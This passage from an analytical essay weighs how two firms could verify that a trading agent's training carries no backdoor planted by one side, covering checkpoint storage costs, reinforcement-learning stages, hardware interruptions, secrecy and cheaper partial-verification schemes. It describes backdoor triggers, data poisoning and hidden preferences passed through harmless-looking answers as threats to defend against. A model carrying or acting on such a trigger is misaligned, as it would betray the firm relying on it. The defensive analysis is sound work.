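At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 14 petabytes would cost $280,000 a month, or $6.7 million over a two-year contract. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would save space by keeping only the weights from the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. But B might not become suspicious until months after the run. If training repeats exactly, A can keep a few permanent checkpoints and recompute the others on request.

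### Why frontier runs are harder than their size suggests

The reference run covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed collection of data. After pre-training, Kimi K2's developers used reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. If A's agent practises with a live price service, nobody can make that service give the same answers a year later. A can log the answers, but B can't tell whether A invented them. B would need either to have the service sign each answer or to limit practice to a simulator that both firms can run. The agent's own messages are easier to check, because DeepSeek's exact arithmetic covers running the model as well as training it.

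Later training also has many stages. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all. B would have to verify every expert, because Draganov and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a hidden preference through harmless-looking answers. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) went through 12 stages, including four rounds of reinforcement learning and a merger of two experts. If each stage of an honest run had a 0.5% chance of failing its audit, about 6% of honest runs would fail at least one audit.

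Developers also change their plans during training. When reinforcement learning on mathematics left the small K2-Horizon model with too little variety in its answers, its developers began alternating between mathematics and coding. A would make such decisions after seeing the seed and the results, which a recipe fixed in advance is supposed to prevent. The firms could agree beforehand on how to handle common problems and let a neutral engineer decide the rest, but that engineer would need to understand the run as well as A does.

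Hardware failures cause further interruptions. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes software to keep training going on up to 12,288 processor units. Liu and Sharma's rule that an abandoned attempt counts as a failure would be too strict at this scale, but an exception for crashes would give A a reason to fake them. If the run resumed on fewer chips, an exact replay would also have to copy the new arrangement of chips, because that arrangement can change the order in which numbers are added.

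Some developers use chips from several makers. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* reports that Moonshot AI's disclosures suggest that it uses chips from NVIDIA and a second, unnamed supplier. If B can't identify a chip, it can't measure the chip's normal rounding noise or judge whether to trust the chip's attestation.

Secrecy makes these problems worse. For some closed models, Epoch AI has to infer even the amount of training compute from benchmark scores. Proofs can hide a developer's methods, but B may need to see those methods. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the architecture private, so the proof would not reveal a trigger built into it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, including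 experiments and generating synthetic data. B would have to trace the synthetic data back to the models that generated it, and those models may have triggers of their own.

### Verifying a small policy or only the last stage

A and B could avoid most of these costs by committing to a much smaller network. Training 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens would take one H100 about 50 minutes and cost $2.50. A full cryptographic proof would cost $2,500 even if it were 1,000 times as expensive as the training, though MPC might still take decades. The small network could set prices, quantities and delivery dates, and an ordinary language model could write the messages but not change the terms. B would have to make sure the small network received its figures directly, since the language model could otherwise misreport them.

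A network that sees only a few figures can't respond sensibly to a strike or a new customs rule, so the firms would lose much of their reason for using an agent. If they send such cases to the unverified language model, that model can contain the escape clause.

Alternatively, they could keep the large model and verify only its fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues call this the natural starting point for proofs, because only a small adapter changes. At the same rate as before, proving 10,000 examples of 2,048 tokens for a model with 49 billion active weights would cost about $15,000. But such a proof, like a joint seed, can't rule out a trigger already in the base model.

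Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that if a model's pre-training isn't verifiable, nothing built on the model is either. That is right if B wants proof that the agent contains no planted trigger. Verified fine-tuning alone still makes it harder for A to plant one, because A would have to get the trigger from the base model's developer or from someone who had poisoned the developer's data. The developer wouldn't know the contract's terms, but a phrase that makes the model obey whatever follows it would work in almost any contract.

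B could reduce this risk by having the firms approve five base models from unrelated developers and choose one by joint coin flip after fixing the recipe. If A had bought a trigger for one of them, it would have a one-in-five chance of being able to use it. This wouldn't help against poisoned web pages that all five developers had collected.

The developer of a base model could also pay for verification once and pass the cost on to its customers. If signed update records added $3.8 million to the cost of the reference run and 1,000 pairs of firms split that equally, each pair would pay $3,800. That is a small expense for a large supply contract, but A and B can't buy this verification for a model whose developer kept no such records.
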